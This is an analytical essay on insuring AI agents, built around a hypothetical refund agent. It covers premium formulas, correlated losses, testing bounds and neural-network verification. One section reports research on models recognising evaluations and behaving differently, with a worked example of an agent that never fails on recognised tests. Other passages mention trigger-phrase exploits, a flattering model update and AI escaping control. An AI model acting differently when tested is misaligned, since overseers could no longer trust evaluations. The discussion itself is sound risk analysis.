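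The method first sorts the logged actions into types, such as reading a file, changing a database or moving money. It then scores each action by how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened in the task, and how clearly the log would connect it to a loss. It multiplies the result by a score for how hard the action is to undo. Reading a file changes nothing, so its score is always zero.

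The score for the whole task weights the average action at 60% and the most dangerous fifth at 40%, so that one deletion still noticeably affects the score among hundreds of harmless reads. A formula converts this score into a probability of loss. The method then calculates the expected claim from this probability, the value of the customer's data and the terms of the policy.

The premium is:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

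Here θ is an ordinary loading and λ determines how much the insurer charges for the tail, meaning the rare but very large losses.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that repairs faulty code and then updates a company's live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. After the agent edits the code and runs a test, the estimated probability of a loss is still only 5.9%. It then changes the live database without a trial run, and the estimate rises to 22.6%. By the end of the task it is 22.1%.

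With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues estimate that the worst 5% of cases cost about $18,327 on average. Their premium of $12,324 is the expected loss plus 5% of that loss (θ = 0.05), 30% of the worst-case average (λ = 0.3) and $50. The worst-case average looks too low. If a failure always cost $29,200 and happened 22% of the time, the worst 5% of cases would all be failures, so their average would be $29,200 and the premium about $15,600.

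In a test of the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer, a single price for all customers differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average. When the price depended on the customer, the task and the log, the average error fell to $569.

An insurer should expect a smaller improvement in practice. The uniform price ignored customers' assets, which any insurer would ask about and which averaged between $2,000 and $250,000 depending on the type of customer. The simulation also generated each log from the task's true probability of failure, with some random noise, so the logs were bound to be informative. Real logs were much less informative. On 5,000 logs from coding agents, the score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

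Xu and colleagues also examined what would happen if the score triggered controls, such as a human review before a dangerous action. On 1,000 real coding logs, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100, with an intervention in 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule that intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool left that average at about $5,000 and intervened in 25.7% of tasks. Accurate pricing without controls didn't reduce these losses, since a premium only changes who pays for them.

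Xu and colleagues derived these dollar amounts from their own rules, not from insurance claims. The rules assign a loss to each log and assume how much of it a review would prevent. An expert who checked 300 of the labels accepted 295 unchanged, but fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say their results are suitable for comparing pricing policies but not for setting actual prices.

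The simulations of an insurer's finances are perhaps more relevant to interpretability. Premiums that took little account of the tail almost never covered a year's claims and costs, even when the insurer had the better risk estimates from the logs. Premiums were sufficient in 23.8% of simulated years with λ at 0.3 and in 79.8% with λ at 1. But higher premiums made insurance worthwhile to customers for fewer tasks. With no charge for the tail, it was worthwhile for every simulated task, but at λ = 1 it was worthwhile for only 51.5%, or 67.5% if the insurer also used controls. Even with a better estimate of p, this insurer would therefore still have to charge for capital to be solvent.

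The method works only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions, which makes the refund agent a good candidate. Its logs could show that it had begun approving unusually large refunds, and a control could stop the next one. But if the agent has a weakness that no fraudster has tried to exploit, a year of its logs could look the same as those of an agent without that weakness.

### When many policies fail at once

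Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, or $10,000 per policy.

If the losses are independent, the insurer will usually pay between $4 million and $16 million. Its payments will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and the only possible cause of loss is a defect in it that has a 1% chance of appearing each year. Each policy still has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, and the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year. But it now pays $1 billion in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. If it charged only the expected loss, it would need 100 years of premiums to cover the $1 billion.

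This is accumulation risk. An accumulation factor like the 1.3 in the refund agent's premium would raise the insurer's annual premium income from $10 million to $13 million, still far short of $1 billion. So the insurer has to limit how many customers with the same exposure it takes on, or pass some of the risk to someone else.

Xu and colleagues prove that selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Let q be the probability of a shared failure, μ₁ the average claim per policy when it happens, and μ₀ the average claim when it doesn't. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

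q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

This limit doesn't depend on the number of policies. In the example with the shared defect, q is 0.01, μ₁ is $1 million and μ₀ is zero, which gives a standard deviation of about $99,500 per policy. If losses were independent, it would be about $3,150 per policy for 1,000 policies and $315 for 100,000. Most real portfolios will fall between these two cases, but even a partly shared risk is a serious problem. If the shared defect accounted for only half of the expected loss, the standard deviation would never fall below about $70,000 per policy, seven times the expected loss.

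Better knowledge of p doesn't remove this risk either, because the two portfolios in the example have very different risks even though the insurer knows the exact probability of a loss on each policy. To help with accumulation, interpretability would have to show which failures customers have in common. For example, it might show whether a weakness in the refund agent comes from the foundation model or from something the company added.

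*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independent losses among six conditions that make a risk insurable. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with what insurers publicly say they cover, and concludes that dependence on a few foundation models is the clearest new problem for insurability. It also cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, one of Trout's co-authors. He told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one customer, but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that causes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers.

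Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one of their models could quickly affect every application built on it. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering, and withdrew the update about a week later.

A defect at one provider might not affect all of its customers. Each provider offers several models that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues say that most developers of AI applications keep another provider's model as a backup. But a backup helps only when someone notices the problem. The refund company would switch models during an outage, but it might not notice if its usual model started accepting a new kind of forged receipt.

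Customers of different providers can also suffer losses together. Fraudsters might find a trick that works on every company's models, or a court ruling might make all deployers liable for something they had assumed was lawful. Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Agents from different businesses may also trigger one another, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues consider this last possibility badly neglected and estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study it full-time.

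Insurers think accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable because most deployments are still narrow. For now, they control it with exclusions and low limits.

### Mutual pools and state backstops

If 1,000 companies ran refund agents with the same weakness and fraudsters exploited all of them, the losses would total $5 billion. That could ruin one insurer, but the insurance industry could pay it. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope, with some strain, with catastrophes in the low tens of billions. They expect almost no private cover for losses above about $50 billion, and their examples of such catastrophes include terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and AI systems escaping human control.

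Mutual pools and state backstops are meant for catastrophic losses, and mainly for the companies that develop the most advanced models. A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Trout and colleagues describe one in which the leading AI developers would insure one another, so each would have a financial reason to check that the others were being careful. US nuclear operators already have such a mutual, which charges safer plants lower premiums.

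A pool could add to its funds by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money is set aside in advance, which makes the cover reliable but expensive. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Someone must still estimate p, because investors need an estimate to decide what interest to demand.

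Governments would pay for losses too large for private arrangements to cover. This follows the model of the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues credit this arrangement with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market.

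A promise of public money can also encourage carelessness, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the US backstop for terrorism insurance has had this effect. They suggest that governments attach conditions, such as security requirements or contributions to the cost. Governments could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models, which no private tester could produce.

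It is less clear that the nuclear industry's layer of cover would work for AI. The pool would have few members, so a catastrophe at one of the largest would leave only a handful of others to share the cost. Their models might also have the same weakness.

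## How much can testing alone guarantee?

The most direct way to learn about p is to give the refund agent many test requests and count the severe failures. Finding none limits how large p can plausibly be, because a large p would make that result unlikely, but it doesn't show that p is zero.

### The rule of three

If the tests are independent and the agent fails each one with probability p, it passes a single test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% bound, we look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

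(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes n tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability p is no more than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. "95% confidence" means that if p were above the bound, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that also depends on what we had reason to believe about the agent before testing it.

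| Tests without a severe failure | 95% bound on p | Expected severe losses per year at the bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | $150 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | $5 million |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | $500,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | $50,000 |

An agent that does a million tasks a year could pass 100,000 tests without a severe failure and still have 30 severe failures a year in use. Bounding the rate of severe failures at 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million clean tests, as many tasks as the agent normally does in 30 years.

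One severe failure during testing raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The developer would presumably fix the fault, but the fix might introduce a new one, so the count of tests has to start again from zero.

An insurer may care less about a bound than about the chance that the next year passes without a claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate this chance for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of a further period t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 100,000 clean tests, the refund agent would therefore have only an even chance of handling the next 100,000 requests without failure, and a 9% chance of lasting a full year. After 30 million clean tests, its chance of lasting the year would be 97%.

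### Why frequent errors are easier to price

Ordinary errors are much easier to measure because the agent makes enough of them to count. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on self-driving cars, shows that estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)² failures, or about 96.

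The refund agent makes an ordinary error once in 1,000 requests, so it would make 96 errors in about 96,000 requests, or five weeks of normal use. The insurer could then estimate the expected annual cost of these errors, $50,000, to within about $10,000. After a full year and 1,000 errors, the margin would shrink to about $3,000. No theory of how the network works would improve that estimate enough to matter.

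If p is 1 in 10 million, measuring the rate of severe failures to the same 20% precision would require 960 million requests. In live use, that would take 960 years and cause $480 million in losses.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when rules called for critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. For a system with a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is 114 years.

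They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate a program's reliability from its improvement after each bug fix. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Each bug is harder to find than the one before, since the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

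Kalra and Paddock repeat the calculation for cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so 1.6 million miles without a crash, about a month's driving, would show that the fleet's crash rate was no worse than that of human drivers. The refund agent's two kinds of failure differ in the same way.

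The refund company might try to avoid the problem by having a second AI model check the agent's decisions. If each model missed 1 forged receipt in 10,000, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 1 in 100 million. A few hundred thousand tests of each model would then be enough to support that figure.

Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming that failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, written to the same specification, each processed 1 million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. A forged receipt good enough to deceive one language model is probably more likely than the average forgery to deceive another. To find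 out how often both models fail on the same input, the company would have to test them together, and a bound of 1 in 100 million would again take 300 million tests.

### Faster tests and better starting points

These results don't rule out testing the refund agent millions of times. Flight software processes ten or more inputs a second, so a test at normal speed takes as long as the flight. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. They calculate that testing to aircraft standards would take about 16 months for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

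The refund agent is closer to this exception than to an aircraft. It receives a request about every 32 seconds, and its developer can run many copies at once. If each test takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies can complete 30 million tests in three and a half days. At a hypothetical price of one cent per test, the tests would cost $300,000, far less than one severe failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They say the main doubts are then about the test environment and the "oracle", the procedure for judging whether each answer was right. They also argue that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise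 argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

A reliable oracle would be hard to build for the refund agent. No company could have staff read 30 million test results, so another program would have to grade them. If that program missed half of all severe failures at random, the bound would double, and the developer could compensate by running twice as many tests. But if it accepted the same forged receipts as the agent, even a billion tests would not detect those failures.

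Developers can also get more from testing by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 includes a professionally forged receipt, and severe failures happen only on these requests. To show that p is below 1 in 10 million, the developer only needs to show that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 professional forgeries, which takes 3,000 clean tests instead of 30 million.

This is a simple form of importance sampling, which *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes for self-driving cars. Testers generate dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then weight each result by the situation's real frequency divided by its frequency in the tests. A version that learns which situations are dangerous has made evaluating automated vehicles 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

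This reduction in testing depends on knowing which requests can cause severe failures. If the refund agent can also fail severely on an ordinary request with an unusual turn of phrase, 3,000 tests with forged receipts provide no evidence about that failure. The assumed frequency of each kind of request must also be right. If professional forgeries make up 1 request in 1,000 rather than the assumed 1 in 10,000, the true bound is ten times higher. Even without a proof, an explanation of the network could help if it identified which requests the testers should concentrate on.

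Evidence gathered before testing can also reduce the number of tests required. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) ask an assessor for a single prior belief, such as 90% confidence that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many probability distributions fit this belief, and their method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests, so that it adds no optimism the assessor didn't express.

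With 90% prior confidence, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million, but with only 10% it rises to 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor of the refund agent who is already 90% confident that p is at most 1 in a billion needs about 7.5 million clean tests to become 95% sure that p is below 1 in 10 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs about 52 million to become equally sure.

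Strong prior evidence can therefore replace about three-quarters of the tests, but someone has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety systems that don't use machine learning and can be verified by conventional means. For the refund agent, this could be a few lines of ordinary code that cap every payment and block access to the company's accounts. Such evidence is harder to find for the network itself. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning rules out most established assurance methods, which makes operational testing more important. A faithful explanation of the network might eventually supply the missing prior evidence, but it would have to justify a stated level of confidence.

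### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any system's outputs into ranges that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Like the rule of three, it requires no knowledge of how the system works.

Suppose the refund agent estimates how much each customer is owed, and the company wants a range that contains the correct amount at least 90% of the time. It proceeds as follows:

1. It collects nine past requests for which staff have established the correct refund, and which played no part in the agent's training.
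2. It runs the agent on each request and records how far the estimate was from the correct amount. Suppose the errors, in order, are $1, $2, $3, $4, $6, $7, $9, $12 and $20.
3. It takes the largest error, $20, as the margin.
4. When a new request arrives and the agent estimates $80, the company reports a range of $60 to $100.

This works because, if the new request is the same kind of case as the nine old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest, and otherwise it is no more than $20, the largest of the old errors. The argument holds whether the agent is good or bad, but a worse agent would have larger errors and therefore wider ranges.

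With n past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 99 cases and a 10% miss rate, it is the 90th smallest error.

The guaranteed 90% is an average over all requests, so if refunds above $1,000 make up 5% of requests, the range could miss every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. It is also an average over the sets of past cases that the company might have collected. With only nine cases, the true rate for any one set could be well above or below 90%, though larger sets reduce this variation.

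Conformal prediction also needs many past cases to guarantee a very low miss rate. The rank (n + 1)(1 − α) can't exceed n, so a miss rate of 1 in 10 million requires at least 9,999,999 past cases with known correct answers. With fewer cases, the method can guarantee that rate only by giving a range that includes every possible refund.

The main assumption is that the past cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the cases is equally likely, so their contents give no clue about which one came last. Independent requests from an unchanging group of customers meet this condition. Requests from before and after the company starts selling a new type of product may not meet it, and requests from fraudsters who have learned which receipts the agent accepts do not.

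### When users are looking for failures

The rule of three depends on a similar assumption, that requests in use are drawn from the same distribution as the tests. This assumption can fail with fraudsters, because they don't choose their requests at random.

Suppose the refund agent gives access to the company's accounts when a request contains one unusual phrase, which honest customers use once in a billion requests. A developer who runs 30 million realistic tests has a 3% chance of finding this weakness. The tests will probably find no failures, and the resulting upper bound on the failure rate, 1 in 10 million, will be correct for honest customers. If a fraudster then discovers the phrase and uses it 100 times in a year, the agent fails on 1 request in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the bound.

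Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers could not predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. With fraud, the environment also reacts to the system. Someone whose forged receipt is rejected can change the image and try again, so later attempts depend on the results of earlier ones.

### When a model recognises a test

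A language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, so tests can mislead in a way that they didn't for older software. Researchers call the ability to detect these signs evaluation awareness.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a concern for anyone testing refund agents.

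That study asked the models directly, so it doesn't show how often they consider the question unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) offers some evidence. When an automated auditor put the model through staged scenarios, the model said in about 13% of the transcripts that it might be in a test. This figure may understate the model's awareness, since it could detect a test without mentioning it. Neither figure shows how often a model would have behaved worse if it had believed the test was real use.

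The effect on a guarantee could still be large. Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of tests and never fails severely on those, but behaves normally on the rest. Only 3 million of 30 million clean tests are then informative, and the bound rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. If the agent recognises every test, the tests put no bound on its failures in use, however many the developer runs.

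Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real customers' requests. This works well for ordinary errors, where the agent only has to approve or reject a refund. But to test for the severe failure, developers have to give the agent what appears to be access to the company's accounts. Using the real accounts would risk the loss the test is meant to prevent, so they have to build an imitation. Any flaw in it could show the agent that it is being tested.

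## What can be proved about a network without understanding it?

Testing checks one input at a time, so a fraudster may always find an input that the testers missed. Formal verification checks a whole set of inputs at once. Someone specifies the set and a property that the network's outputs should have for every input in it. An algorithm then uses the network's weights to try to prove the property. It either succeeds, finds a counterexample (an input in the set for which the property fails), or runs out of time.

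A proof of this kind covers inputs that nobody thought of, and it holds even if the network can recognise a test. The algorithm treats the network as a large set of equations, so nobody needs to know what any unit does.

### Local robustness

Researchers most often prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most δ.

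Suppose the refund agent uses an image network to label photographs of receipts as genuine or forged, and the network has rejected a forgery. If the network is locally robust around that image, a fraudster can't get it accepted by slightly altering its pixels. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each number can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, there are up to 3^3,072 altered images, a number with 1,466 digits. A single proof can cover all of these images, which would be impossible to test one by one.

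Local robustness doesn't make the original answer correct. A network that wrongly accepts a forgery may just as robustly accept every slightly altered copy.

### Exact answers

Verification is hard because of the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the operation that replaces a negative total with zero. If we knew whether each unit's total was positive or negative, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But each unit has two possible states, so 300 units have 2^300 combinations, too many to check one by one.

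Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, avoids most of these combinations. It begins by letting some units break the ReLU rule, then adjusts their values step by step until every equation and rule holds or it reaches a contradiction. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of a unit, only after correcting that unit five times. After it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds it had worked out often determined the states of the rest.

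Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and either recommends a turn or reports "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took more than four and a half days in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network gave the wrong advice, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining.

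Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network once, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Their proof shows that a network can represent a famous logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the task is to choose which letters are true so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

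1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + C))

This equals 1 if at least one letter is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n only if every clause holds. An algorithm that could quickly decide whether any network's output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. But this result concerns the hardest networks, and a verifier may still be fast on the ones people use.

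### Bound propagation

A faster approach is to calculate a range of outputs that can be wider than the true one but never leaves out a possible output. Bound propagation does this by starting with a range for each input and calculating a range for each unit, layer by layer. If the whole final range is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it is unacceptable, the network may still be safe, because the range may include outputs the network can't produce.

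For example, let x be between 0 and 1, and consider a network that computes:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The answer is always 0. But if we bound the two terms separately, each lies between 0 and 1, so their difference could be anything from −1 to 1. This calculation ignores the fact that both terms come from the same x. If a later layer multiplies the result by 10, the range becomes −10 to 10, although the output is still always 0. Real networks contain many relationships like this that are harder to spot, and ignoring them makes the bounds looser from layer to layer.

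Better verifiers keep some of these relationships by bounding each unit with a formula in x instead of a pair of numbers. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the verifier computes the difference exactly, as x − x = 0. When x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, ReLU bends at zero and no straight line fits it exactly, so the verifier bounds it between two lines. The line (x + 1)/2 lies above it, and any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. With α = 0, these bounds allow a difference anywhere from −1 to 1, but α = ½ narrows the range to −½ to ½.

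The verifier can remove the remaining error by splitting the problem at the bend. For x below zero both terms are 0, and for x above zero both are x, so the difference is exactly 0 in each case. This strategy, called branch and bound, can eventually give an exact answer, but each further split can double the number of cases.

The tool alpha-beta-CROWN combines these steps. It searches for the best slopes such as α, splits units where necessary, and runs many cases in parallel on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools of this type again performed best.

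In the example, a person who noticed that the two terms were identical could have skipped the slopes and the splitting. Researchers who build proofs from an explanation hope that understanding a network will reveal many such shortcuts. The next section examines this approach.

### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtain a guarantee without analysing the network's weights. They turn the network into a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and returns the most common answer. Slightly altering the original image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

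Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, p₂ the probability of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer can't change for any alteration smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. R measures the total alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An alteration of size 1 could change one pixel by 255, the largest possible amount, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

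The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the developer has to estimate it from samples. Suppose the receipt network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "forged". By the rule of three, p₁ is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. With two possible labels and σ = 0.5, R is then about 1.37. The certificate therefore has up to a 5% chance of being wrong because the sample was unrepresentative. Taking about seven times as many samples can reduce this chance to one in a billion at the same R.

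Smoothing works with networks of any size, which in 2019 made it the only certified defence shown to be feasible on ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs. The best classifier for alterations of up to 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images and provably right on 49% under any alteration within that limit. For alterations of up to 3, the provable figure fell to 12%. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times for each decision. It is also unclear what it would mean to add bell-curve noise to text, such as a customer's written complaint.

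### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers each year on hardware of equal cost. Eleven teams took part in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them, or 94%. A verifier can solve a problem either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 cases, 59% of all the problems in the track, and found a counterexample in the other 1,182 it solved.

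Its results varied greatly between types of network:

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in specified situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for similar sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
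| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The first row shows clear progress since Reluplex, as three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem. The overall success rate is less informative, because entrants vote on which sets of problems count and some proposers remove the easiest ones. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, since alpha-beta-CROWN proved every property of the largest network in the table but fewer than two-thirds of those for the small transformers.

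The sentence classifiers come closest to the refund agent's work. One detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning, drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers, and checked whether the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box. A fraudster's rewording might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample might be a point in the box that no real sentence produces. The proof also does not cover the language model that does the conversion.

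Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner. Some errors come from bugs and others from rounding, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that rounding kept Reluplex from fully guaranteeing its results. A longer-term aim of the competition is to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check, which would let an insurer rely on a certificate without trusting the tool that produced it.

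### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than networks built only from ReLUs. Their attention mechanism scores how relevant each part of the input is to every other part, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. These attention weights change with the input, unlike the network's trained weights.

Suppose there are two parts, each with a score between 0 and 1. Either part's attention weight can be as high as 0.73, but they can't both be that high, because the weights must add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately doesn't account for this constraint, and the same problem arose with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

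*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this part of the problem exactly. It proves that the worst case always occurs when every score is at the top or bottom of its range. With 100 scores there are 2^100 such combinations, but sorting reduces the number the verifier must check to one that grows linearly with the number of scores. The paper also proves that no method can get tighter bounds from the ranges alone, so a verifier would need to know how the scores vary together. The method proved robustness for more inputs than earlier methods did, but the tests used small image models.

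The transformers in VNN-COMP are also small, with two or three layers, and the proposers simplified them to make verification feasible. The property allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that one tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 problems, compared with the winner's 123. But the proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, which makes false proofs hard to detect on these problems, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere.

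A language model with 7.6 billion weights would be 100,000 times as large as the largest of these transformers. It would also do a different job. The transformers in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), for example, classify text, such as by judging whether a review is favourable. The refund agent writes replies and takes a series of actions, each of which affects what it reads next.

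### What an insurer could do with a certificate

A proof is most useful to an insurer when it covers every input the network can receive. Suppose a small network sets the refund amount from five numbers, such as the order value and the days since purchase, and a verifier proves that the amount never exceeds the order value. The insurer could leave the risk of overpayments by that network out of its price without knowing how often any request occurs, because no request could cause one. The developer would need a new proof each time it retrained the network.

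A property that would rule out the refund agent's severe failures is much harder to write down. Nobody can express "all forged receipts" as ranges of pixel values. Researchers prove local robustness partly because it is easy to state, but a local proof covers only one receipt and its close copies, and a year's use includes many others. Whether a proved property is the one that matters is a separate problem, discussed in a later section.

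An insurer could combine such proofs with sampling. Researchers ran a verifier on 10,000 test images for one image network in the competition, which had been trained to be easy to verify. The network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved that it would still classify 66% of the 10,000 correctly after any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. A proved limit like this on a system's error or accuracy is called a certified bound. If the images were a random sample of those the network will receive, an insurer could say with 95% confidence that the network would classify at least about 65% of future images correctly despite any such change.

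The proofs remove the uncertainty about small alterations, but the insurer still has to sample the receipts. To show that fewer than 1 in 10 million receipts are vulnerable, it would need about 30 million successful proofs, the same as the number of tests without a failure it would need if it had no proofs. At 100 seconds each, the proofs would take one machine about 95 years, or 1,000 machines five weeks. They also wouldn't cover a completely different forgery.

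The insurer would also have to estimate how much of the loss comes from the kind of attack that the proofs rule out. If p is 1 in 10 million, severe failures cost $500,000 a year on average. Perfect protection against small pixel changes is then worth $50,000 a year if such changes cause a tenth of those failures, and nothing if fraudsters never use them.

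## Can an explanation of a network become a proof of its performance?

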